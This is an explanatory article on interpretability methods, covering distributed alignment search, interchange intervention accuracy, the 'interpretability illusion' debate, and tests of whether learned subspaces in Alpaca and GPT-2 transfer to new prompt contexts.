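# Cross-context generalization of learned alignment subspaces as a test of genuine features

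## What is an alignment subspace, and how is its accuracy measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network as an algorithm that a person could follow. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they represent. Alignment subspaces are a proposed partial solution. An alignment subspace is a part of the activations that researchers have matched to a single variable in a hypothesized algorithm. "Alignment" here means a correspondence between an algorithm and a network, not the more familiar sense of making AI systems act in line with human values.

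Researchers learn these subspaces from examples that usually share one task and one phrasing. A subspace may therefore work well because the network uses it, or only because it fits those examples. Testing it in a new setting is one way to tell the difference, but judging how good that test is requires first defining what it means for a subspace to "work".

### Features as variables of an algorithm

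The usual framework is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for the whole field. It treats both the network and an algorithm the network might carry out as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm has far fewer variables than the network. It describes the network faithfully when changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. On this view, a feature is whatever plays the role of a variable in an algorithm that the network carries out.

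Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a concept off a network's activations. But the concept may be present without affecting anything downstream, so a successful probe does not show that the concept has a causal role, as Geiger and Ibeling's group point out. Showing a causal role requires intervening on the activations.

Most of what follows uses one example, from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions, plays the Price Tagging game. A prompt tells the model to say yes only if an item costs between, for instance, 2.50 and 7.50 dollars, and otherwise no. The prompt then gives an amount, and the model answers "Yes" or "No". All the numbers are between 0.00 and 9.99, and the two bounds are 2.50 to 7.50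 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside these limits. Within them, it answers about 85% of prompts correctly.

How does it do so? Wu and colleagues wrote down four candidate algorithms, each with at least one intermediate quantity, or high-level causal variable:

- "Left boundary" computes whether the amount is above the lower bound, and leaves the check against the upper bound to the output step.
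- "Left and right boundary" computes both checks as separate true-or-false variables and answers "Yes" if both are true.
- "Mid-point distance" computes the middle of the price bracket, then compares the amount's distance from it with half the bracket's width.
- "Bracket identity" stores the two bounds together as one interval and passes it to the output step.

All four give the right answer to every prompt. Watching Alpaca's answers will therefore never separate them, however many answers one collects.

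### One swap, step by step

An interchange intervention does separate them. It runs the network on one input, the base, while setting a chosen part of its activations to the value it takes on another input, the source. Wu and colleagues give a pair of prompts that shows why this is informative. The base has the bracket 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50. The source has the bracket 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. The correct answer to each is "No", since 1.50 is too low and 9.50 is too high.

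In the "left boundary" algorithm, the variable is false for the base (1.50 is not above 2.50) and true for the source (9.50 is above 3.50). Suppose we change only this variable in the base computation, replacing its value with the one from the source. The output step then receives "true" for being above the lower bound, checks that 1.50 is below 7.50, and returns "Yes".

The researchers perform the corresponding intervention on the network, Alpaca. They pick a location, meaning one layer and one position in the text, then run Alpaca on the source prompt and record the activations there, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Next, they run it on the base prompt up to the same location, replace the part of the vector they suspect carries the variable with the corresponding part of the source vector, and run the remaining layers. If the most probable next word is now "Yes", the network and the algorithm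 agree on this pair.

The pair is useful because each prompt produces a "No" by itself. If the overwritten part held only the final answer, the swap would replace one "No" with another. The rival algorithms also predict "No". Under "bracket identity", the swap imports the bracket 3.50 to 8.50, which excludes 1.50. Under "mid-point distance", it imports a mid-point of 6.00, which is 4.50 dollars from the amount, when the limit is 2.50. A "Yes" from Alpaca would therefore be evidence for a boundary check and against both alternatives.

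### Why a subspace, and how to find one

Individual neurons, the single numbers in the vector, are the natural candidates for "part of the activations", but a network may not store one variable per neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly the neuron-by-neuron approach can fail, using a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two bits. The network's two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and its output is true if their sum exceeds 1.8.

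With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first bit gives the algorithm 1 and 1, so it returns true. In the network, the hidden neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the base and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. Overwriting the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network returns false. The swap fails, even though the network solves the task perfectly, because the first bit is spread over both neurons. Rotating the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees before the swap recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward then gives a sum of 1.88, so the network returns true.

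In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and Wu's group introduced with this example, learns it. The rotation is the alignment map, a re-description of the activations in new coordinates, and the coordinates that it assigns to one variable span that variable's alignment subspace. Write b for the base activation, s for the source activation, and W for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace. In the notation of Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, a method for narrowing down where to search, the swap is then

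h = b + WWᵀ(s − b)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two activations. Multiplying by WWᵀ keeps only the part of that difference that lies inside the subspace. The new activation h therefore matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. The swap changes nothing if the subspace has no dimensions, and it replaces the entire vector if the subspace fills the whole space.

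Training uses pairs like the one above. For each pair, the algorithm supplies a target answer, here "Yes". The network runs with the swap made under the current rotation and assigns a probability p to the target. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is −log p for a single correct answer, summed over all pairs. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce this loss, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

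Learned subspaces can be much more accurate than groups of neurons. Geiger and Wu's group also trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For the algorithm that computes both relations, they searched groups of neurons by brute force and found none where swaps gave the right output more than 60% of the time. With DAS they reached 100%.

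For Alpaca, the rotation is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so DAS has about 16.8 million numbers to adjust at every location, which is a lot of freedom for a measurement method. Rotations are still more restricted than the general theory requires, since it allows any invertible map. With no restriction on the map, one can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

### Learning the size as well

In plain DAS, the researcher has to choose how many dimensions to give each variable. With too few, the subspace may miss part of the variable. Trying every size would take thousands of training runs at each location in Alpaca, and trying only a few risks missing the right size.

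Wu and colleagues' extension, Boundless DAS, learns the size along with the rotation. The difficulty is that a number of dimensions is a whole number, and gradient descent needs something that it can change smoothly. So they line up the rotated coordinates in order and give each variable a stretch of them, between a left edge l and a right edge r that can move continuously. Coordinate number i then takes this fraction of its value from the source:

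m = sigmoid((i − l)/β) × sigmoid((r − i)/β)

The rest, 1 − m, comes from the base. The sigmoid is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the temperature β controls how sharp the edges are. Training starts with β at 50 and ends with it at 0.1. A coordinate one step inside an edge gets a factor of about 0.505 from that edge at the start and above 0.999 at the end. For the final evaluation, the researchers round every fraction to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary subspace and an ordinary swap.

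In the runs that found an alignment, each variable's subspace ended up with 5 to 10% of the representation. In the other runs, the subspace shrank to nothing. The narrow subspaces may show that Alpaca stores a boundary check compactly, but some of the shrinkage may come from the training recipe. The code that Wu (2023) published to reproduce the left-boundary result in *Boundless DAS* adds a penalty on subspace width to the loss, which pushes training toward narrow subspaces. The published objective does not include this penalty.

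### Scoring a subspace

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a plain-language account of the Alpaca work, illustrates a perfect score with a network that computes (a + b) × c, where some part of the network holds a + b. If that part's value from a run on (1 + 2) × 3 is put into a run on (2 + 3) × 4, the network should output 3 × 4 = 12. If this works for every pair, IIA is 100%. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task.

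Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the model, though perhaps not the only correct one. Chang and colleagues hold that a high IIA supports the correspondence on the pairs evaluated, but does not by itself establish that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The more cautious view seems right for experimental work, because the formal guarantee concerns all inputs and an experiment samples only a few thousand pairs. The Price Tagging template alone allows some 250 million different prompts, and far more pairs.

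An IIA below 100% is harder to interpret, because a useless subspace can still score above zero. Suppose the two prompts above exchange roles, so that the one with the amount 9.50 becomes the base. Its answer is "No", and the algorithm still returns "No" after the swap, so a swap that had no effect on the network would pass this test. The more pairs of this kind a data set contains, the higher a useless subspace will score.

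Researchers therefore need a baseline for comparison. One option is to replace the learned rotation with a random one. This gives an IIA of about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and about 0.60 for "mid-point distance" and "bracket identity", because the swap changes the correct answer less often in the data for the latter two. Another option is the score of a dummy that always gives the most frequent answer, which was 66% in one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons. The dummy's score helps researchers detect when gradient descent has found a subspace that only biases the network towards "Yes" or "No", regardless of what the source contains. Such a subspace will score about as well as the dummy, and a random rotation is unlikely to produce one.

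Wu and colleagues use Alpaca's accuracy on ordinary prompts, 0.85, as the ceiling for IIA, because there is little reason to expect the model to do much better during a swap. The table gives the best IIA they found for each algorithm, along with that value rescaled so that the random-rotation floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Floor (random rotation) | Position between floor and ceiling |
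|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 0.48 |

An IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above what a random rotation gets. The two boundary algorithms reach the ceiling, while the other two get less than halfway there from the random baseline. Both boundary algorithms can be right, since "left boundary" is "left and right boundary" with one of the checks folded into the output step. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best over all the layers and positions tried, and over three training runs at each, but all four algorithms were scored this way.

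Task accuracy is a rough guide to what a good subspace should score rather than a strict ceiling, since two of the scores exceed it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts the model into a better state than it would have reached on its own. They also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly, where task accuracy is zero, and still found an IIA of up to 0.71 for "left and right boundary".

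### What held-out pairs can test

The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers and is trained on 20,000 examples, so it may have memorized its training pairs. The main accuracy tables from the first DAS experiments do little to rule this out, because they report accuracy on the training data. Wu and colleagues instead scored each finished subspace on 1,000 examples kept out of training. Wu's published code does the same on a smaller scale. It generates 10,000 pairs, trains on 8,000, uses 1,000 to check progress and tests on the last 1,000, where the left-boundary subspace scores 0.96.

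That is good evidence against memorization, but all 10,000 pairs come from the same generator. The held-out prompts contain new prices, but the sentence, the position of the amount and the two possible answers are the same, so testing on them can't show whether the subspace depends on any of these constants. This is generalization within a distribution, and a subspace can achieve it and still fail if someone rewords the instruction.

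The Stanford group raise this worry themselves. They note a central criticism of mechanistic interpretability, that results may hold only for one particular set-up of inputs and outputs. To test this, they froze the learned subspaces and changed the prompts, and the scores mostly held up. Whether this shows that Alpaca really computes a boundary check depends on what else could have produced the result. We therefore need to know how a subspace could score well without being a variable in the network's own computation.

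## How can a subspace score well without being a variable the model uses?

A swap changes the answer as the algorithm predicts only if the subspace's contents differ between source and base when the variable differs, and the later layers respond when those contents change. A subspace that holds a variable the network uses meets both conditions. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) noticed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a single learned direction (a one-dimensional subspace) can also meet them by combining two unrelated components, neither of which carries the variable to the output.

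A subspace can score well by combining two directions, one causally disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected direction tracks the variable, but changing it can't affect the output. The dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, so swapping its value alone does almost nothing, but moving it to an unusual value would change the output. Swapping values along a direction halfway between the two does this, because part of the difference in the disconnected direction is added to the dormant one. The output then changes as predicted, but through a route that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

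### An illusion in three coordinates

A small network adapted from theirs has activations with three coordinates, f, c and d, and outputs the sign of f + 2d. The variable is f, which is either 1 or −1. In one set of prompts, context A, c always equals f, but c is the disconnected ingredient because it never affects the output. The dormant ingredient is d, which is always 0 on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it weren't. The hypothesized algorithm returns f, so the right output after a swap is the source's value of f.

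Now swap along the direction (c + d)/√2. Since d is 0 in both runs, source and base differ along this direction by (c_s − c_b)/√2, where the subscripts stand for source and base. Adding that difference to the base activation raises c and d by (c_s − c_b)/2 each. The output is then the sign of

f_b + 2 × (c_s − c_b)/2 = f_b + c_s − c_b

In context A, c_b equals f_b and c_s equals f_s, so the sum equals f_s. The swap therefore succeeds on every pair, and IIA is 1.0. Swapping f itself also always gives f_s, so its IIA is 1.0 too.

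Testing on held-out pairs from context A can't distinguish the two directions, however many pairs there are, because the equation holds for any pair in which c equals f. The (c + d) direction is therefore not overfitted to its training pairs in the usual sense. The training loss can't distinguish the two directions either, because both swaps produce the same sum, not just the same sign.

Training may even lead away from f. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that a loss which keeps rewarding a larger effect on the output favours a direction midway between the change in the activations and the combination of coordinates that drives the output. In context A, with coordinates in the order f, c, d, those two directions are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the midway direction is about (0.71, 0.44, 0.55). When the base has f = −1 and the source has f = 1, swapping f moves the sum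 from −1 to 1, while swapping along the midway direction moves it to 3.16. If the network's confidence grows with the sum, the midway direction has a lower cross-entropy than f, and DAS will settle on it.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Like other transformers, it keeps a running vector at each word, called the residual stream, which every layer uses as input and adds to. Attention heads add information from other words, and MLP layers add the results of processing each word separately. An MLP layer expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 hidden activations, then compresses them back to 768 with a matrix called the down-projection. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the down-projection's output. Activity along those dimensions is therefore causally disconnected,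 even if it tracks something important in the residual stream.

The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, such as "Mary and John met at the park, and John threw the ball to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add a signal to the residual stream for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but the earlier work had found no significant role for it, so it was a good place to look for a false positive.

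Makelov's group used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after the layer. Each test swap took the name position from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, which should make the model answer "John". The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one fell, where 100% means the preference disappeared on average. It also shows how often the answer flipped, which is the IIA on these pairs.

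| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that survives the down-projection | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

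Swapping the activation along the MLP direction moves the model almost halfway to switching its answer, but swapping the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the model's preference for the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a disconnected component, which cannot affect the output by itself. The disconnected and connected components have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that makes an illusion strongest. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, keeps nearly all its effect after removal of the part that does not affect the name-copying heads. The heads that write the position signal are also the only components whose output along this direction depends on the order of the names.

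To check whether the MLP was doing something useful after all, the researchers gave an MLP of the same size random weights and learned a direction in its hidden activations. They then added the change that each swap made in this MLP's output to the real layer's output. This worked even better than the direction in the trained MLP. The random weights can't have encoded the task, so the effect must come from the layer's position between the two groups of heads.

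They also found the illusion in factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. They used 40 pairs of facts to learn directions in MLP layers that would make the model complete, for example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping activations along these directions often changed the answer, but swapping only the part that survives the down-projection, or the whole layer, did not.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the developers of DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reran the name task and got nearly the same numbers, an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They read the 4% as a failure to find any structure, given that the model gets about 92% of the sentences right. The other measure, the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name, can be large even when the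 answer doesn't change. If the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the preference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that a single component usually contributes only part of a signal, so three components like this one would together flip the answer.

Both points are fair. The 46.7% shows that the swap opens a normally inactive route, but researchers who go by IIA wouldn't be fooled, because an IIA of 4.2% is too low to persuade anyone. With a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP, IIA rises only to 13%.

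The factual-recall swaps did flip answers, but Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is ordinary overfitting. Makelov's group fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. Testing it on held-out pairs would reveal the overfitting.

In their reply, Wu's group also object to the test that keeps only the part of a direction that later weights can use. In the three-coordinate network, the output depends on f and d in the proportion 1 to 2, so the usable part of the f direction is (0.2, 0, 0.4). A swap along this vector has only 20% of the effect of swapping f, and Wu's group conclude that the test would reject the true direction. But the swap is weak only because the vector is 0.45 long. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov's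 code, the swap has 100% of the effect, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply. The objection therefore fails as stated. However, the same is true of the (c + d) direction, since a network with a single output has only one usable direction, so the test cannot tell the two directions apart in this network. In GPT-2, the down-projection preserves up to 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different usable parts.

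The deeper disagreement is over the word "illusion". One can rewrite the sum in the three-coordinate network as

f + 2d = f + (c + d) − (c − d)

On ordinary inputs in context A, the three terms on the right equal f, f and −f. So one could say that the network holds three copies of the variable, two of which cancel, and that swapping c + d changes only one copy. Wu and colleagues argue that this description is as good as the original, because causal abstraction has no preferred coordinates. They would regard a well-supported case in a real model as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

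Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but reject it for GPT-2. In GPT-2, rotating the illusion away would mix an MLP's coordinates with those of the residual stream, although the two seem to do different jobs. They also find it implausible that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. They argue that any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream is likely to contain an illusory direction, and the experiment with random weights suggests that the MLP need not have learned anything for this to happen.

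Nobody has settled this, but there is now better evidence on how common the effect is. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions at 18,221 places in six small language models and compared each with a swap of the whole state at the same place. At 4,300 of them, the learned direction moved the answer significantly although swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, which is the pattern an illusion would produce. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input and nine in ten below 43%. They ran largely through changes in attention, whereas the original case ran through an MLP's down-projection. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison does not show whether such an effect is an illusion or latent structure. The comparison would also miss the (c + d) direction, because swapping all three coordinates in context A has exactly the same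 effect, giving f_s.

### What a change of context adds

Wu and colleagues claim that the two descriptions are equally good only in the sense that no one can tell them apart using interventions drawn from the data distribution. Their claim does not cover what happens when the distribution changes.

Suppose that in context B, c is still 1 or −1 but is now unrelated to f. With d at 0, the network still outputs the sign of f, so it answers every prompt correctly and its ordinary accuracy does not reflect the change in c. The swap along (c + d)/√2 still produces the sum f_b + c_s − c_b, but c can no longer substitute for f in that sum. The table gives four pairs, with activations in the order f, c, d. The source has f = 1 in all of them, so the right output is always positive.

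| Context | Base | Source | Base after the swap | f + 2d | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| B | (−1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| B | (−1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | No |
| B | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | No |

In half of the pairs from context B, the source and base have the same c. The swap then does nothing and the network returns the base's f, which is right only if the source has the same f. In the other half, c differs and the output takes the sign of the source's c, which matches the source's f half the time by chance. If the source and base have the same f in half of all pairs, IIA is 0.5, the same as for a swap that changes nothing. Swapping f itself still gives the source's f on every pair and scores 1.0.

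Held-out pairs from A could not show this because c equals f in every one of them, so the two swaps have the same effect on the output. Only a pair in which c and f differ can distinguish them. A useful change of context must therefore break the correlation that the spurious subspace depends on. Weakening the correlation does less, since the (c + d) direction would still score 0.86 if c matched f on a random 90% of prompts.

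Some experimental evidence supports looking at new contexts. In the example, a successful swap sets d to 1 or −1, values that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied such departures from a network's natural activations in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, and showed that a swap that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another. They also learned alignments on one group of classes in a synthetic task and tested them on a second group. The further the swaps had pushed activations from their natural distribution, the lower the accuracy on the second group, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

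Testing on new wording alone may not be enough, though. Makelov and colleagues trained their MLP direction on two sentence templates, and the 46.7% is its result on a third, with new names, places and objects. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, learned directions also continued to exceed the effect of the whole input on new templates in all 13 cases on the two-name version of this task. On other tasks, this excess often disappeared when the template or construction changed.

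The correlation is probably harder to break in the name task because of where it comes from. In context A, c matches f only because of the choice of prompts, and other prompts can separate them. In GPT-2, however, the MLP computes its hidden activations from the residual stream, so its disconnected dimensions pick up the position signal whenever it is present. The original toy network is an extreme case, since its weights copy the input into both c and f, so no prompt could put it into context B.

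## How is the test run, and what did it find in Alpaca?

The test is to learn a subspace on one set of prompts, the training context, and then apply it unchanged to a different set, the test context. Transfer accuracy is the subspace's IIA on pairs from the test context. If the subspace's success depends on a correlation found only in the training prompts, transfer accuracy should fall.

### The procedure

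As in any DAS experiment, the researcher first writes down an algorithm, generates base and source pairs, and learns a subspace at each layer and token position that might hold the variable. The researcher then uses held-out pairs from the training context to choose which of these sites to keep, and keeps the directions, number of dimensions, layer and position fixed from then on. Finally, the researcher generates new pairs in the test context, with target answers from the same algorithm, and measures IIA on them.

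Choosing the best layer and position from many candidates is also a form of fitting. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which looks for reusable interfaces inside models, chooses layer 19 of a Qwen model using validation data, because picking the best layer on the test data would inflate the score. It also reports the score at every layer, which shows that layer 19 lies on a broad plateau and is not an isolated spike.

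*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) chooses a layer without running any interventions. For each pair i, it takes the difference dᵢ between the two activations and predicts it as the difference between two learned vectors, one for each value of the variable, using vectors fitted on other items. The chosen layer is the one with the highest

R² = 1 − Σ‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖dᵢ‖²

where d̂ᵢ is the prediction. No layer can win because a swap happened to work there. The drawback is that this criterion, like a probe, could favour a layer where the variable is easy to read but has no effect.

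The researcher has to define the token position by its role, such as "the last token of the prompt", so that the definition still works when the context changes. If the test prompts begin with an extra sentence, the 80th token is no longer the same word. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by letting the position depend on the prompt.

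Transfer accuracy means little until one knows what a useless subspace would score in the same context. This floor depends on how the researcher draws the pairs. Wu, Du and Pimentel (2023), in *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms*, a tutorial on the Price Tagging game, include a sampler for the "left boundary" algorithm that first picks "Yes" or "No" as the target answer with equal probability. It then picks one of the arrangements of base and source amounts that lead to that target. There are four for "Yes", and in two of them the base prompt's own answer is already "Yes". There are five for "No", and in four of them the base's own answer is "No". A swap with no effect on an otherwise accurate network would therefore score

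0.5 × 2/4 + 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.65

while a network that always gave the same answer would score 0.50. One run in the tutorial trains a subspace at token 78 but swaps at token 75 in the final test. It scores 0.64, about what a swap with no effect would get.

The network's task accuracy in the test context serves as a rough ceiling. If the network answers only 60% of the new prompts correctly, a low transfer accuracy may reflect its trouble with the prompts and have little to do with the subspace. Rescaling transfer accuracy between the floor and this ceiling, as in the comparison of Alpaca's four candidate algorithms, gives a normalized score:

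(transfer accuracy − floor) / (task accuracy − floor)

Mueller and colleagues use a ratio of the same form to score circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) makes a simpler adjustment. It reports a learned subspace's score only as the margin over the scores of control swaps, one of which uses a random subspace.

The last comparison is with refitted accuracy, which is measured by running DAS again in the test context. If the frozen subspace scores 0.55 and a new one at the same site scores 0.90, something at that site can still control the answer as the algorithm predicts, but the frozen subspace doesn't capture it. If the new one also scores 0.55, the problem may lie with the site or the algorithm.

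### Choosing what to change

Different changes of context break different correlations, as the table shows for the Price Tagging game.

| What changes | Example | What a spurious subspace might rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | A different price bracket | The size of the amount, whatever the bounds are |
| Irrelevant text | An unrelated sentence before the instruction | The token's place in the prompt, or the usual opening |
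| Wording | "Say no unless the price is at least 2.50 and at most 7.50 dollars" | A particular phrase or word order |
| Answer format | "True" and "False" in place of "Yes" and "No" | A push towards one particular word |
| Task | Asking which of two items costs more | Something that exists only in this game, such as whether a price is acceptable |

A failure is harder to interpret after a change of task than after a change of bracket, because a network may well use different algorithms for different tasks. Changing the input values, irrelevant text or answer format leaves the problem the same, so these changes are a natural place to start. Wu and colleagues tried all three on Alpaca.

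### The checks on Alpaca

For the first check, the researchers retrained the "left boundary" subspaces with the bracket fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 dollars. They then froze the rotation and tested it with a bracket of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars.

Fixing the bracket during training makes the test more demanding. In the training context, "above the lower bound" means the same as "above 5.49 dollars", so DAS could have found a subspace that tracks only whether the amount is above 5.49. The test context has a different lower bound. Suppose the base amount is 1.00 and the source amount is 4.00. Only the source is above the new lower bound, so the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce a "Yes". But both amounts are below 5.49, so a subspace that tracked that threshold would hold the same value in both runs, and Alpaca would still answer "No" after the swap.

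The same failure would occur for every pair with one amount below the new bracket and the other inside it. If Wu and colleagues drew their pairs as the tutorial's sampler does, such pairs make up 22.5% of the total, so such a subspace would score at most about 0.78. The actual score was 0.95, the same as Alpaca's task accuracy.

In the second check, Wu and colleagues put 20 short, irrelevant sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Badgers brew the finest coffee", in front of the instruction. According to Stanford's summary, the sentences appeared only at test time, so DAS could not have learned to ignore them. The third check tested whether subspaces learned with "Say yes …, otherwise no" also worked with "Say True …, otherwise False". Both checks used the "left and right boundary" algorithm, for which the best IIA on the original prompts was 0.86.

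| Prompts | Task accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with the original heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training bracket (5.49 to 8.49) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket (2.51 to 5.51) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence first | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

In every row, the best IIA is within 0.01 of task accuracy. The paper's text gives the drops in the last two rows as 2% and 1%, but both are drops from 0.86 to 0.83, or 3 percentage points.

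The heatmaps in the last column show the IIA at every site that Wu and colleagues tried. The sites cover every fifth layer from 0 to 30 and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. A correlation near 1 means that sites with high scores on the original prompts also tend to have high scores on the new ones. The best IIA doesn't show this, because it could come from a different site in each context. But correlation ignores the overall level, so it would still be 1 if the IIA fell by 0.20 at every site.

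### Why the answer words matter near the output

The correlation was lowest when the answer words changed, and much of the drop came from the last token of the prompt. Leaving out the top three layers at that token raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca combines its working variables with the possible answers late in the computation.

By their account, Alpaca has finished its boundary checks around layer 10, at token 75, and later copies the results to the final token, where it must also produce an answer word. A direction that DAS learns in the upper layers may therefore mix a boundary check with a push towards the word "Yes". When the prompt asks for "True" or "False", the base and source runs may differ little along that direction, because the model is preparing other words. The swap then has little effect, and the model tends to give the base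 run's answer. A direction in the lower layers avoids this problem because it does not yet represent the answer words.

This explanation fits the heatmap, but Wu and colleagues infer it from where the scores fall. Checking which words the late directions promote would test it more directly. The result still shows why it helps to look at each site separately, since the best IIA of 0.83 doesn't show that some of the subspaces stopped working.

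### The normalized score

With a random rotation, the IIA for "left and right boundary" falls from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10, token 75. Using 0.53 as the floor, the normalized score for the prompts with irrelevant sentences is

(0.83 − 0.53) / (0.84 − 0.53) = 0.30 / 0.31 ≈ 0.97

The True/False check has the same accuracies and so the same score. But in both cases the floor comes from a single site and the original prompts. Wu and colleagues did not publish a random-rotation score for either new context, and a useless subspace might do better or worse there than on the original prompts.

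The choice of floor matters little for these two results because transfer accuracy is so close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.66, the score from always giving the most frequent answer in another of the paper's comparisons, the normalized score would still be 0.94. The floor would matter much more for a middling result. A transfer accuracy of 0.70 would give a normalized score of 0.55 with the lower floor and 0.22 with the higher one.

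Wu and colleagues did not report refitted accuracy either. It would probably have added little here, since the original subspace's accuracy was already close to task accuracy and a new subspace could hardly do much better.

### Weak points

The Price Tagging game has only two answers, so even a useless subspace is right on half the pairs or more, and each success is weak evidence. A task with many possible answers is a stricter test. Mueller and colleagues' example is swapping the carried digit in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the network should answer 32 instead of 42 after the swap. A subspace that merely disturbed the computation would be unlikely to produce exactly 32.

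DAS has done poorly on such tasks. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, its best layer reached 65% for the carry in Llama 3.1 and 35% in Gemma 2, which is no better than chance. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied Boundless DAS to additions in two versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The two prompts in each pair had opposite carries into one column, and only that column's digit was supposed to change. One version gave the full predicted answer on 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs, and the other on 12.5%. DAS failed to find a subspace in these cases, so there was nothing to transfer. But DAS can work on tasks with more than two answers. On four-option multiple-choice questions, its best layer scored between 91% and 100% for the position of the right answer in the three models that Mueller and colleagues tested.

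Using task accuracy as the ceiling may also make the normalized score too high. On prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, the best IIA for "left and right boundary" was 0.88, only slightly above the 0.86 for all prompts. Task accuracy on this subset is 1.00 by construction, so with the same floor of 0.53, the normalized score would be 0.74, compared with 1.03 on all prompts. Some of this shortfall may be harmless, because a swap combines the boundary checks of two prompts, and a model that gets both prompts right may still mishandle the combination. Even so, Alpaca's ordinary errors can't easily explain why about one swap in eight fails. Mueller and colleagues discard examples that the model gets wrong before they compute IIA, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat their context checks this way.

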